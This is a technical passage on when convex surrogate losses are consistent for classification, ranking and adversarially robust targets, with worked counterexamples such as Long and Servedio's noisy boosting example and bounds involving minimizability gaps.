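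The worst case grows linearly in $B$ for the hinge loss, quadratically for the squared hinge and exponentially for the exponential loss. The error can be as high as $\nu(B-1)^2/128$ for the squared hinge and $\nu(e^{(B-1)/4}-1)/12.8$ for the exponential loss, both capped at 1/8. (The paper prints $e^B$ in the second formula, but the general inequality behind it gives the smaller exponent.) If $B$ is 1,000 and $\nu$ is one in 100,000, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 1%. On some data sets that meet the same assumption, the squared hinge reaches 7.8% and the exponential loss 12.5%. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows linearly, as it does for the hinge loss, because both losses grow linearly for large mistakes.

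This ranking of losses is based on their worst cases. It is nearly the reverse of a ranking by optimisation speed, where smooth losses with strong curvature do well. It matters most when a few examples are far on the wrong side of any good boundary.

### Random label flips

In the 90% example, no line could match the Bayes classifier. Long and Servedio (2008) proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* that a class containing the Bayes classifier isn't necessarily safe either. Their result concerns boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost, which build a weighted sum of simple classifiers by lowering a convex loss one weight at a time. It covers every convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero for large margins. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. The hinge loss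 doesn't, because its slope jumps at its corner, but the 90% example covers it.

Their data set has two features and four examples, all with the label +1:

- one "large margin" example at $(1, 0)$
- two copies of a "penalizer" at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$
- one "puller" at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$

Here $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The first feature is positive for all four examples, so its sign classifies them all correctly. If each label is flipped independently with probability $q$, for any $q$ between 0 and 1/2, the Bayes classifier doesn't change, since +1 is still the more likely label for every example. Yet for every such loss and every $q$, there is a $\gamma$ for which the linear model with the lowest risk misclassifies both penalizers, so its error rate on the original labels is 50%.

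The table below shows results for the logistic loss with $q=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$. The second column uses the best weights for a model that ignores the second feature.

| | Weights (3.04, 0) | Weights (2.92, 3.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (1, 0) | 3.04 | 2.92 |
| Score at (0.05, −0.05), twice | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Score at (0.05, 0.25) | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| Logistic risk with flipped labels | 0.564 | 0.541 |
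| Error rate on the original labels | 0% | 50% |

The best score at each point would be $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. To reach it at the three small examples through the first feature alone, the model would need a weight of 44. The large-margin example would then also score 44, and its flipped copies would incur a very large loss. This loss keeps the first weight near 3. Raising the second weight brings the puller closer to its best score but puts the penalizers slightly on the wrong side of zero, where mistakes add little loss. Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between "a lot of cheap errors and relatively few expensive errors".

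The linear class in this example contains the Bayes classifier but not the Bayes-optimal scores, since no pair of weights gives a score of 2.2 at all three positions. So Ben-David and colleagues' condition, that calibration is relevant only if the class includes the Bayes classifier, is necessary but not sufficient. Papers that prove boosting consistent assume that weighted sums can get arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk of any function. That assumption fails here, so their results don't conflict with this example.

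Two common remedies for overfitting, stopping boosting early and limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values, don't help. Long and Servedio rotate the data so that the bad solution lies along a single feature, and the algorithm then reaches it in one step, too soon for early stopping to prevent it. The journal version, Long and Servedio (2010), shows that for any limit on the weights, some data set still brings the error rate as close to 50% as desired.

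### Is the loss or the linear class to blame?

Many later papers cited this result as a flaw of convex losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the class of linear models causes the failure. They first strengthen the negative result by extending it to proper losses that treat the two labels differently and so can't be written as a function of the margin. With some of these losses, the trained classifier does even worse than a coin flip. They then introduce a boosting algorithm that follows the same general recipe as the one that fails but can also build decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and some other models.

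In their preprint *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) trained linear models, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the noisy data with four losses, three of them standard. When $\gamma$ was small enough, the linear models did no better than a coin flip with any of the four losses. The trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always reached the Bayes prediction.

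A tree needs only a single step on this data, which exaggerates its contrast with the linear models. All four examples have the same label, so a constant score of 2.2 is optimal, and the linear models fail partly because they have no constant term. If we add a mirror image of each example, at $-x$ with the label −1, a constant term no longer helps, by the symmetry argument from the 90% example. The best linear model still gets half of the data wrong, while a tree that splits on the sign of the first feature gets everything right.

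Mansour and colleagues show that, for trees in general, flipping labels at a rate $q$ below 1/2 doesn't change the predictions as long as the loss treats both labels alike. If a share $p$ of the examples in a leaf had the label +1, the share after flipping is $q+(1-2q)p$, which is on the same side of 1/2 as $p$. The proof assumes training on the whole distribution. On a finite sample, a tree that keeps splitting can memorise flipped labels, which their analysis doesn't address.

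Another fix is to keep the linear class and change the loss. Label flips turn an error rate of $E$ into $q+(1-2q)E$, so they preserve the order of all classifiers by error rate. Minimising the zero-one loss on the noisy labels would therefore select a perfect linear classifier, if the computation were feasible. The failure requires both a convex loss and a class that can't produce the best scores, so changing either one fixes it. The reply's practical lesson is that the class is often easier to change.

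### A convex loss that ignores label flips

Van Rooyen and colleagues had proposed another way out in 2015, the "unhinged" loss $1-m$. It is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero, so it can take arbitrarily large negative values, and the weights need a limit on their length. For this loss, $\phi(m)+\phi(-m)$ is always 2. The expected loss after flips is then

$$(1-q)\,\phi(m)+q\,(2-\phi(m))=(1-2q)\,\phi(m)+2q$$

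Flipping labels only rescales the risk and adds a constant, so it can't change how any two models rank. Straight lines are the only convex losses with this property. If $\phi(m)+\phi(-m)$ is constant and $\phi$ is convex, then $\phi$ is also concave, so it must be a straight line.

*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that this robustness can be worthless. Under the unhinged loss, the best weights point in the direction of the average of $yx$, the label times the input. This is a nearest-centroid classifier, which doesn't take into account where the boundary between the classes is. Suppose all labels are +1, with a quarter of the data at $(1, 0)$, a quarter at about $(0.05, 0.999)$ and half at $(0.05, -0.1)$. The first feature again classifies everything correctly. The average input is about $(0.288, 0.200)$, and its product with the third point is −0.006, so the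 unhinged loss gets half of the data wrong even without noise. The loss is still robust, in that adding noise doesn't raise this error rate.

The unhinged loss rewards increasing the margin on an example the model already classifies correctly as much as it rewards correcting a mistake. Long and Servedio note that it has still given reasonable accuracy on natural data, where it behaves much like naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent.

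### Bounds for a restricted class

An H-consistency bound is a regret bound for the models in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. Let $R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest risk under a loss $\ell$ that models in the class reach or approach. Ideally, we could bound how far a model's error rate is above $R^*(\mathcal{H})$, the best error rate in the class, using only how far its surrogate risk is above $R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})$. The 90% example shows that no such bound holds in general, because the hinge loss's best line has zero surrogate regret but an excess error of 80 percentage points.

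The bounds therefore contain another term, the minimizability gap. At each input $x$, let $C^*_\ell(\mathcal{H},x)$ be the lowest conditional risk that any model in the class can reach there. A different model may be best at each input. The gap is

$$G_\ell(\mathcal{H})=R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H})-\mathbb{E}_x\big[C^*_\ell(\mathcal{H},x)\big]$$

It measures how much a single model loses by having to serve all inputs at once. The gap is never negative, and it is zero if one model is the best in the class at every input. The general form of the bound, as Zhong gives it, is

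$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal{H})+G_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\phi(h)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})+G_\phi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

for every model $h$ in the class and every distribution, where $\Gamma$ is an increasing, concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$.

For cross-entropy with two labels, measured with natural logarithms, and a linear class with unlimited weights and constant term, this becomes

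$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\big(R_{\log}(h)-R_{\log}^*(\mathcal{H})+G_{\log}(\mathcal{H})\big)}\;-\;G_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal{H})$$

For linear models with unlimited weights and constant term, this inequality is the older bound from the ψ-transform, written with different terms. Inserting the definition of the gap cancels $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ on each side, leaving the model's risk minus the average of the pointwise best. These linear models can produce any score at any single input, so their pointwise best is the same as that of the class of all functions. Zhong notes that in such cases the gap equals the approximation error, the difference between the best risk in the class and the best risk of any function.

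The bound changes if the class limits the scores. For linear models whose constant term is at most $b$ in size, the worst input has all features equal to zero, because the scores there can only range from $-b$ to $b$. For the hinge loss, $\Gamma(t)$ is then $t/\min(b,1)$, so with $b=0.5$ the bound on the error is twice as high as with unlimited scores. For cross-entropy with $b=1$, the bound allows an error rate of 100% once the total inside the function that replaces the square root reaches 0.38, compared with 0.69 if scores are unlimited. Zhong also gives bounds of the same form for neural networks with one hidden layer, with a limit on the network's weights in place of $b$.

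In the one-dimensional example, each position has a line that classifies it correctly with an arbitrarily large score, so the pointwise best is zero for the error rate and both surrogates. Each gap therefore equals the corresponding lowest risk in the class.

| | Error rate | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk of any line | 0.10 | 0.945 | 0.678 |
| Average pointwise best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
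| Minimizability gap | 0.10 | 0.945 | 0.678 |

The hinge loss's best line has a surrogate regret of zero, so the bound limits its error rate to 94.5%, close to the true rate of 90%. But no line on this data has an error rate above 90%, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them. For cross-entropy, the square root is 1.16, which also allows every line. As Mao and colleagues point out, the gap is a constant that depends on the class and the distribution, so more data and longer training reduce only the regret.

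A better $\Gamma$ doesn't help either. Mohri and Zhong's linear-core loss with logistic curves has a linear bound, but its lowest risk on this data is about 2.30, at a weight of about −2.2. That line is wrong 90% of the time, like the others. The gap is also 2.30, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

Limiting the weights reduces the gap but weakens the rest of the bound. Suppose there is no constant term and $w$ must be between −1 and 1. The lowest possible hinge loss at the inner positions is now 0.95, and the gap falls from 0.945 to 0.09. But a score with the wrong sign there can now have a hinge loss as little as 0.05 above that minimum. Dividing 0.09 by 0.05 gives a ceiling of 180%.

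On the data set with flipped labels, the gap for the error rate is zero but the surrogate's gap is large. The sign of the first feature is the best classifier at every input, so $G_{0\text{-}1}$ is zero. The lowest logistic risk of any linear model is 0.541, and the lowest risk possible at each input averages 0.325, so $G_{\log}$ is 0.216. The bound then allows an excess error of up to 0.66 on the noisy labels, and the trained model's actual excess error is 0.40. Despite its name, an H-consistency bound therefore doesn't imply that minimising the surrogate within the class also minimises the error rate, unless the surrogate's gap is zero.

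### When the gap vanishes

The gap is zero if the class contains all functions, or if it can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible surrogate risk. The second condition comes from the boosting literature and is hard to verify on real data.

An easier case to recognise is a realizable distribution, which is one on which some model in the class makes no mistakes. Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, prove that the gap for cross-entropy is then zero if the class is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class. This holds because scaling up a perfect model's scores raises the probability of every true label towards 1, which brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

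A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimising it over the class gives zero error on every realizable distribution. A margin loss $\phi$ has this property if it never increases, approaches zero for large margins and is positive at zero, and if the class is closed under scaling. The lowest surrogate risk on a realizable distribution is then zero, and since every mistake incurs a loss of at least $\phi(0)$, the error rate is at most $R_\phi(f)/\phi(0)$. The hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet the conditions on $\phi$.

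Ben-David and colleagues state that every convex calibrated loss has this property for linear models, but the squared loss is a counterexample. Suppose 10% of the data is at $x=-0.1$ and labeled −1, while 45% is at 0 and 45% is at 1, all labeled +1. A boundary at −0.05 separates the labels perfectly. The line with the lowest squared loss is about $0.42x+0.62$, which gives $x=-0.1$ a score of 0.57 and so misclassifies every negative example. Scaling up a perfect line doesn't lower the squared loss, because the loss penalizes margins above 1.

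In ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound for cross-entropy implies realizable consistency, since the gap vanishes. This fails in learning to defer, where a model can predict a label or pass the input to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a version of cross-entropy for this task that has an H-consistency bound. When the expert is right, it adds $-\ln p_y$ for the true label and $-\ln p_d$ for deferring, although either choice would be correct. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the loss is at least $2\ln 2$, or 1.39, even for a model that makes no errors. Scaling the scores of a perfect model makes one of the two terms grow without limit, so the proof above doesn't work. Later work found that the loss isn't realizable H-consistent.

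A loss by Mozannar and colleagues uses $-2\ln(p_y+p_d)$ in this situation, which approaches zero whichever correct choice the model makes. They showed that this loss is realizable H-consistent, and Mohri and Zhong proved that it is also Bayes-consistent and belongs to a larger family of losses with both properties. The stronger guarantee made little difference on three data sets. New losses from this family had the highest accuracy, but they led the best of the older losses by at most 0.16 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

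### What to do about a large gap

Nobody knows the gap on real data, but two simple measurements can reveal a problem. The first is the training error under the target criterion. It is 90% in the one-dimensional example, so reversing every prediction would cut it to 10%. The second is the surrogate risk of a much larger class of models. If this risk is far below that of the class in use, and the difference persists on held-out data, the smaller class is far from the best scores.

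**Changing the class or the features.** Adding a cubic term to the one-dimensional model reduces both its hinge risk and its error rate to zero, because the score $20.1x-21.1x^3$ has a margin of at least 1 on all four groups. Adding only a squared term doesn't help, because its best weight is zero by symmetry, so the trained model is still wrong 90% of the time. A larger class helps only if it contains scores closer to the best ones. It also needs more data, since it can fit noise more easily.

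Removing information can also help. Clipping the feature to the range from −0.05 to 0.05 removes the leverage of the outer examples. The label is then +1 for 90% of the examples at 0.05 and for 10% of those at −0.05, and a linear model can produce the best score at both values. Minimizing any of the usual convex surrogates now gives a line with 10% error, which is worse than the cubic model but far better than the 90% error that the same losses give with the full feature.

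**As with representations, one can train a model with each candidate loss and keep the model with the lowest error rate on held-out data.** The candidates should include different class weights, which can matter more than the shape of the loss. In the example with groups of 1%, 10% and 89%, minimizing the plain hinge loss gave a constant prediction that was wrong 10% of the time. Giving the label −1 a weight of 1.1 raises the risk of that constant from 0.20 to 0.22, while the risk of the good line stays at 0.21. The good line then has the lowest risk, and the error rate falls to 1%. Comparing losses fails if every candidate leads to the same mistake, as all convex calibrated losses do in the 90% example.

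**One option is to minimise a loss closer to the zero-one loss.** If the loss is bounded, a few distant examples can't outweigh all the others. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) responds to Long and Servedio by replacing the convex loss in boosting with a non-convex one that still lies above the zero-one loss. The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(km)$ shows why such losses can work. It satisfies $\phi(m)+\phi(-m)=2$, as the unhinged loss does, so label flips don't change how it ranks models. It also approaches zero for large margins, which the unhinged loss doesn't, so on separable data its risk can approach zero only if the error rate does too. Minimising it therefore classifies Long and Servedio's four points correctly at any flip rate below 1/2.

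The difficulty is finding the minimum. In the one-dimensional example, the sigmoid risk is

$$1+0.1\tanh(kw)-0.9\tanh(0.05kw)$$

The risk under the non-convex loss approaches its lowest value, 0.2, as $w$ grows, which corresponds to the line with 10% error. But near $w=0$ it slopes the same way as the risks under the convex losses, so gradient descent that starts there moves to a shallow local minimum at $kw\approx-0.95$, where the risk is 0.97 and the error rate is 90%. Gradient descent reaches the line with 10% error only if it starts above $kw\approx0.95$. With a non-convex loss, it is therefore worth training from several starting points, including some far from zero, and choosing the result with the lowest error rate. With a single feature, one can skip the surrogate and try every possible boundary.

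## Repeat the check for other targets: many classes, ranked lists, robustness

In binary classification, the sign of the score is the prediction. Other tasks require different decisions, such as picking one of a thousand labels, putting ten search results in order, or giving a label that stays correct when someone tampers with the input. We can test a surrogate for these tasks in much the same way, but the test also involves the rule that turns scores into decisions.

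### The general test

Suppose there are $n$ possible labels and a finite list of possible decisions, and that decision $t$ costs $\ell(y,t)$ when the label is $y$. At an input whose labels have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the best decision is the one with the lowest average cost $\sum_y p_y\,\ell(y,t)$. The model outputs a list of scores $u$, and a fixed rule, written pred, converts the list into a decision. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, call a surrogate $\psi$ calibrated for the target if some rule satisfies

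$$\inf_{u:\ \mathrm{pred}(u)\ \text{not optimal}}\ \sum_y p_y\,\psi(y,u)\;>\;\inf_u\ \sum_y p_y\,\psi(y,u)$$

for every set of probabilities. In other words, scores that lead to a suboptimal decision must always cost strictly more than the best scores. With two labels, one score and the sign as the rule, this is the earlier comparison of $H^-$ with $H$. They prove that passing is again equivalent to consistency when the model can be any function.

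A quick way to show that a surrogate fails is to find scores that are best for several sets of probabilities with no optimal decision in common. The decision rule depends only on the scores, so it makes the same decision for all of these sets, which cannot be optimal for all of them. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) shows that no consistent surrogate has such scores, even when the target is a statistic such as the variance, for which no target loss exists.

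Strictly proper losses, such as cross-entropy, pass the check for every cost table, because the true probabilities determine the best decision. But the rule that turns probabilities into a decision has to fit the target. Suppose a film gets one, two or three stars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One star is the most likely rating, but predicting two stars gives a lower expected absolute error (0.7 instead of 0.9).

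- If every wrong answer costs 1, the best prediction is one star.
- If the cost is the distance in stars, the best prediction is two stars, with an average cost of 0.7 compared with 0.9 for one star.
- If the model may abstain at a cost of 0.5, it should abstain, because its best guess is wrong 60% of the time.

The same trained model can serve all three targets, but reporting the label with the highest score is right only for the first.

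### A hinge loss that chooses no class

Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss compares the true label's score with the highest of the other scores:

$$\psi(y,u)=\max\Big(0,\;1-u_y+\max_{j\ne y}u_j\Big)$$

Take the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 again, with the error rate as the target. If all scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label. Raising the first score by $t$, up to 1, lowers the loss to $1-t$ when the first label is correct and raises it to $1+t$ otherwise. The expected loss becomes

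$$0.4(1-t)+0.6(1+t)=1+0.2t$$

so raising the score of the most likely class makes the loss worse. Lowering it doesn't help either, since that adds 0.4 times the size of the change.

If class $k$ leads the runner-up by $g$, the loss is at least $1-g$ when $k$ is correct and at least $1+g$ when it isn't, so the expected loss is at least $1+(1-2p_k)g$. This bound is below 1 only if $p_k$ is above 1/2. Equal scores give a loss of 1, so no other scores do better when no class has a probability above 1/2.

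Changing how ties are broken can't fix this, because equal scores are also best when the second class has probability 40% and the others 30%. If one class has probability 49% and 51 others have 1% each, equal scores are still best, and a tie-break could select a label that is right 1% of the time instead of 49%.

Cross-entropy handles the first example correctly. Its best scores put the first class ahead by $\ln(4/3)$, about 0.29, with an expected loss of 1.089. If the first class doesn't lead, the expected loss is at least 1.096. The hinge loss with scores that sum to zero, from the comparison of representations, also handles it correctly. Its best scores are 2, −1 and −1, with an expected loss of 1.8. If the first class doesn't lead, the expected loss is at least 1.95.

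The Crammer–Singer loss works if every input has a label with probability above 1/2. The expected loss then falls until that label's score leads the others by 1, where the expected loss is $2(1-p_k)$. So the loss is safe on data with fairly clean labels, and its failure matters most where many labels are plausible.

It also passes the check for two of the other targets in the film example. Ramaswamy and Agarwal show that, for three classes, it is calibrated for the target that allows abstaining at a loss of 1/2. The rule is to abstain unless one class's score leads by more than, say, 1/2, and the bound above shows that this works for any number of classes. For three ordered ratings, the rule is to predict the middle rating when the scores are equal. If no rating has a probability above 1/2, the middle one is the best prediction when the loss is the distance between the predicted and true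 ratings.

### How many scores a target needs

Training a model with a million possible labels takes a lot of computation if the model needs a million scores. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a target as the smallest number of scores for which some convex surrogate is calibrated for that target. With $n$ labels, the dimension is at most $n-1$, because $n-1$ of the label probabilities determine the last one.

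| Target | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate with $n$ classes | exactly $n-1$ |
| Distance between ordered ratings | 1 |
| Number of wrong tags among $r$ yes/no tags | at most $r$ |
| Error rate with abstention at cost 1/2 | at most on the order of $\ln n$ |

For ordered ratings, the surrogate can be $|u-y|$ with a single score $u$. The median rating minimizes it and is also the best prediction. Ten yes/no tags have 1,024 possible combinations, but ten scores are enough because the loss is a sum over the tags.

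With $n$ classes, a convex surrogate for the error rate needs $n-1$ scores. Suppose there are three equally likely classes and the surrogate uses a single score. At the best score, the slopes of the three losses, weighted by the class probabilities, add up to zero. (If a loss has a corner there, this holds for a suitable choice of slope.) This is one linear equation in the probabilities, so a whole line of probabilities through (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has the same best score. Moving along the line in one direction makes one class the most likely, and moving the other way makes that class less likely than some other, so no single decision is right for both. Each extra score adds one equation, and with $n$ classes it takes $n-1$ equations to reduce the set of probabilities to a single point.

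Cross-entropy normally uses $n$ scores, but adding the same number to all of them does not change the loss, so it effectively uses $n-1$. No convex surrogate that is consistent for the error rate on every distribution can use fewer.

### What is lost with fewer scores

*Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) studies models that use fewer scores anyway. Each class gets a corner of a shape in a low-dimensional space. Training minimizes the squared distance from the model's output to the correct corner, and the prediction is the class whose corner is nearest. The output with the lowest expected loss is the average of the corners, weighted by the class probabilities.

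Eight classes, for example, can have the three-bit codes 000 to 111, which requires three scores instead of seven. Suppose the classes 110, 101 and 011 each have a probability of 1/3. Each bit is 1 with probability 2/3, so the average code is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the nearest corner is 111, a class with probability zero. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination, and prove that some distribution always produces one when there are fewer than $n-1$ scores.

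Predicting 111 is the best choice if the target counts wrong bits. It gets one bit wrong on average, while predicting any of the three possible classes gets 4/3 wrong. But if the target counts only exact matches, 111 gets the worst possible score because it never matches.

The codes do work for any number of classes when one class has a probability above 1/2, because each bit then matches that class's bit more than half the time. The required probability is higher when the same number of scores must represent more outcomes. With $d$ scores for the $d!$ possible rankings of $d$ items, Nueve and colleagues' guarantee requires one ranking to have a probability above $1-1/d$, which is 90% for ten items.

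They also show how to restore full consistency by training several small models. If four classes sit at the ends of two perpendicular axes in a plane, the first coordinate of the best output is the difference between the probabilities of the two classes on the first axis, and the second coordinate is the same difference for the second axis. Three such models, each pairing the classes differently, compare all six pairs and so identify the most likely class. Together they use six scores, while a single model would need three, but each model is smaller and the three can train in parallel. Making each model smaller is only worthwhile with many more classes.

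### Ranked lists

A search engine has to order $r$ documents for each query. The usual method is to train a scoring function on a convex loss and sort the documents by score. Whether any convex loss makes this method consistent depends on how one measures the quality of the list.

One popular measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. A document with relevance $y$ contributes $2^y-1$, divided by $\log_2(1+\text{position})$, so documents near the top count more. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. The average NDCG of an order is therefore a sum over documents,

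$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(1+\text{position of } i)}$$

where $g_i$ is the average gain of document $i$ after dividing by the ideal total. The best order sorts by $g_i$. It is enough to predict these $r$ numbers, for which squared error works.

Sorting documents by their probability of relevance can give the wrong order. Suppose that with probability 0.45 only document A is relevant, and otherwise only B and C are. B and C are then each more likely to be relevant than A. But a list with two relevant documents has an ideal total of 1.63 instead of 1, so $g$ is 0.45 for A and 0.34 for B and C. The order A, B, C has an average NDCG of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for B, C, A. Training with cross-entropy on each document separately and then sorting by the predicted probabilities gives B, C, A, the worse order.

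### Why sorting fails for some ranking targets

Another measure is pairwise disagreement. The label is a set of preferences such as "document 1 over document 2", and the measure counts the preferences that the ranking violates. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in 2010 that several popular convex losses on document scores fail for this target, and conjectured that all of them do. In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved that no convex loss on $r$ scores passes the check if the documents are ranked by sorting those scores. Their proof also covers mean average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two other common measures of a ranked list.

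Three documents are enough to show the problem for losses that treat all documents alike. Suppose a third of users prefer document 1 to 2, a third prefer 2 to 3, and a third prefer 3 to 1. The orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 each violate one of the three preferences, while the reverse orders each violate two.

1. Take any scores for the three documents. By symmetry, moving each score on to the next document, once or twice, gives the same surrogate risk.
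2. The average of these three lists of scores gives every document the same score. By convexity, its risk is no higher than theirs, so equal scores are as good as any.
3. A tiny change to equal scores produces the order 3-2-1 and barely changes the risk.

Scores that lead to a suboptimal order can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk, and the surrogate fails.

The proof relies on preferences that form a cycle, which can happen whenever different people compare the same items. If the preferences come from yes/no relevance labels, with each relevant document preferred to each irrelevant one, cycles can't occur. The net preference for document $i$ over $j$ is then the difference between their probabilities of relevance, even if the labels depend on each other. Sorting by those probabilities is therefore optimal, and cross-entropy on each document passes the check.

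Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that, in general, replacing sorting with a cleverer rule doesn't help unless the model also has many more scores. For pairwise disagreement over $r$ documents, any consistent convex surrogate needs at least $r(r-1)/2-2$ scores, and $r(r-1)/2$ are enough. The minimum for ten documents is therefore between 43 and 45. The average loss of an order depends on the net preference for every pair, so the model has to estimate nearly all of them. Even with a consistent surrogate and perfect estimates, finding the order that violates the fewest preferences is NP-hard in general.

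Mean average precision (MAP) has a similar problem. For each relevant document, it takes the share of relevant documents from the top of the list down to that point, then averages these shares. The result depends on which documents are relevant together, and $r$ separate scores can't capture that. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's bounds imply that the minimum number of scores for ten documents is between 41 and 55.

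These results allow every possible distribution of labels. If the relevance labels of different documents are independent given the query, sorting by probability of relevance is optimal for both NDCG and MAP. Swapping two neighbouring documents matters only if exactly one is relevant, and then the list is better with the relevant one on top. With independent labels, the document more likely to be relevant should therefore come first.

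### How regret passes between ranking measures

Even when two measures have the same best order, a list that is nearly optimal for one can be poor for the other. AUC, the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order, gives every pair the same weight. If one item out of 1,000 is relevant and a model ranks it second, the AUC is 0.999, but the NDCG is only 0.63.

Pu and colleagues quantify this for a list with $n^+$ relevant and $n^-$ irrelevant items. With $w(i)=1/\log_2(1+i)$, their bound is

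$$\text{NDCG regret}\;\le\;\frac{(w(1)-w(2))\,n^+n^-}{\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}w(i)}\;\times\;\text{AUC regret}$$

In the example the factor is 369, and putting the item second attains the bound. The factor in the opposite direction grows much more slowly with the list length $n$.

| Relevant items | AUC regret to NDCG regret | NDCG regret to AUC regret |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the list | $n\log n$ | $\log n$ |
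| A fixed number | $n$ | $\log^2 n$ |

So a good NDCG constrains AUC more tightly than a good AUC constrains NDCG. The asymmetry can be greater than the table suggests. For one relevant item in 1,000, the formula for the opposite direction gives a factor of 69. Pu and colleagues describe that bound as attainable too, but checking all 1,000 positions gives a maximum factor of 1.11, when the item is last. Their proof counts every step down the list as lowering NDCG by only the small amount that the last step does, but an item that starts at the top first passes through positions where each step lowers NDCG more.

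High accuracy doesn't guarantee the correct order. If two items have a 0.9 and a 0.6 probability of being relevant, a model can swap them without losing accuracy, as long as both scores stay above the cut-off. Conversely, a perfect ranking gives the best accuracy only if the cut-off is where the probability is 1/2, which Pu and colleagues assume. AUC and NDCG don't determine that cut-off, since adding 5 to every score changes neither metric.

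With the right cut-off, their bound multiplies AUC regret by $n^+n^-/(n\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the smallest distance between any item's probability and 1/2. For 1,000 items, half of them relevant, and $\delta=0.1$, the factor is 2,500. An AUC regret of 0.0004 then brings the bound to 1, which makes it useless.

Shortening a ranked list also discards information about the items cut off. A model's regret for precision in the top 10 is at most twice its regret for precision in the top 20, but a model can have a perfect top 10 and very poor items in positions 11 to 20.

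Pu and colleagues also trained recommenders with three losses on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings. Binary cross-entropy treats each item separately, BPR compares pairs of items, and ListNet compares whole lists.

| Training loss | AUC | NDCG, top 10 | Recall, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.9047 | 0.2140 | 0.1574 |
| BPR | 0.9212 | 0.2349 | 0.1871 |
| ListNet | 0.9207 | 0.2434 | 0.1935 |

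BPR ranks first by AUC, but ListNet ranks first by both measures of the top 10. The difference of 0.0005 in AUC could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence of a reversal. The gap in NDCG is more interesting, because the two models look equally good when judged by AUC alone.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

Suppose an attacker who knows the model and the correct label can move each input a distance of up to $\epsilon$, for example by changing the pixels of an image slightly. The target is now the adversarial error rate, which counts an example as wrong if the model gives the wrong label anywhere within that distance of the input. Adversarial training replaces the surrogate loss at each example with its highest value within the same distance.

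In adversarial classification, we cannot choose the best score at each input separately, because a score also affects the loss at neighbouring inputs. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that passing a test at single inputs is therefore necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient. They show that no convex margin loss passes even this test, so none is consistent for every distribution.

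A model can have nearly the lowest possible adversarial logistic risk and still get every input wrong under attack. Suppose two inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of each other and each has either label with probability 1/2. A model that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. Another model gives the first input a score of 0.001 and everything else −0.001. Whatever the correct label is, the attacker can move the input to a point with the wrong sign, so the adversarial error rate is 100%. But the adversarial logistic risk is only $\ln(1+e^{0.001})$, or 0.6936, compared with a minimum of 0.6931. Moving both scores closer to zero brings the risk as close to the minimum as desired without reducing the error.

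Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. For a continuous, nonnegative loss that never increases with the margin and approaches zero for large margins, adversarial consistency holds on every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)\;<\;\phi(0)$$

The left side is $H(1/2)$, the lowest conditional risk when both labels are equally likely. The condition requires a score of zero to have strictly higher risk than some nonzero score in this case. Scores close to zero then add a definite amount of risk, which rules out the model above. A convex loss can't satisfy the condition, because its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero.

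| Loss | $H(1/2)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Consistent on every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-1})$ | 0.5 | 0.731 | yes |
| Ramp, $\min(1,\max(0,1-m))$ | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid is not adversarially consistent, even though it isn't convex. Its values at $m$ and $-m$ add up to 1, so every score is equally good when both labels are equally likely. This symmetry also made it insensitive to random label flips, so the shift that makes it adversarially consistent removes that protection. The ramp is adversarially consistent because its sloping part lies entirely at positive margins. A ramp centred on zero is not, because it has the same symmetry as the sigmoid.

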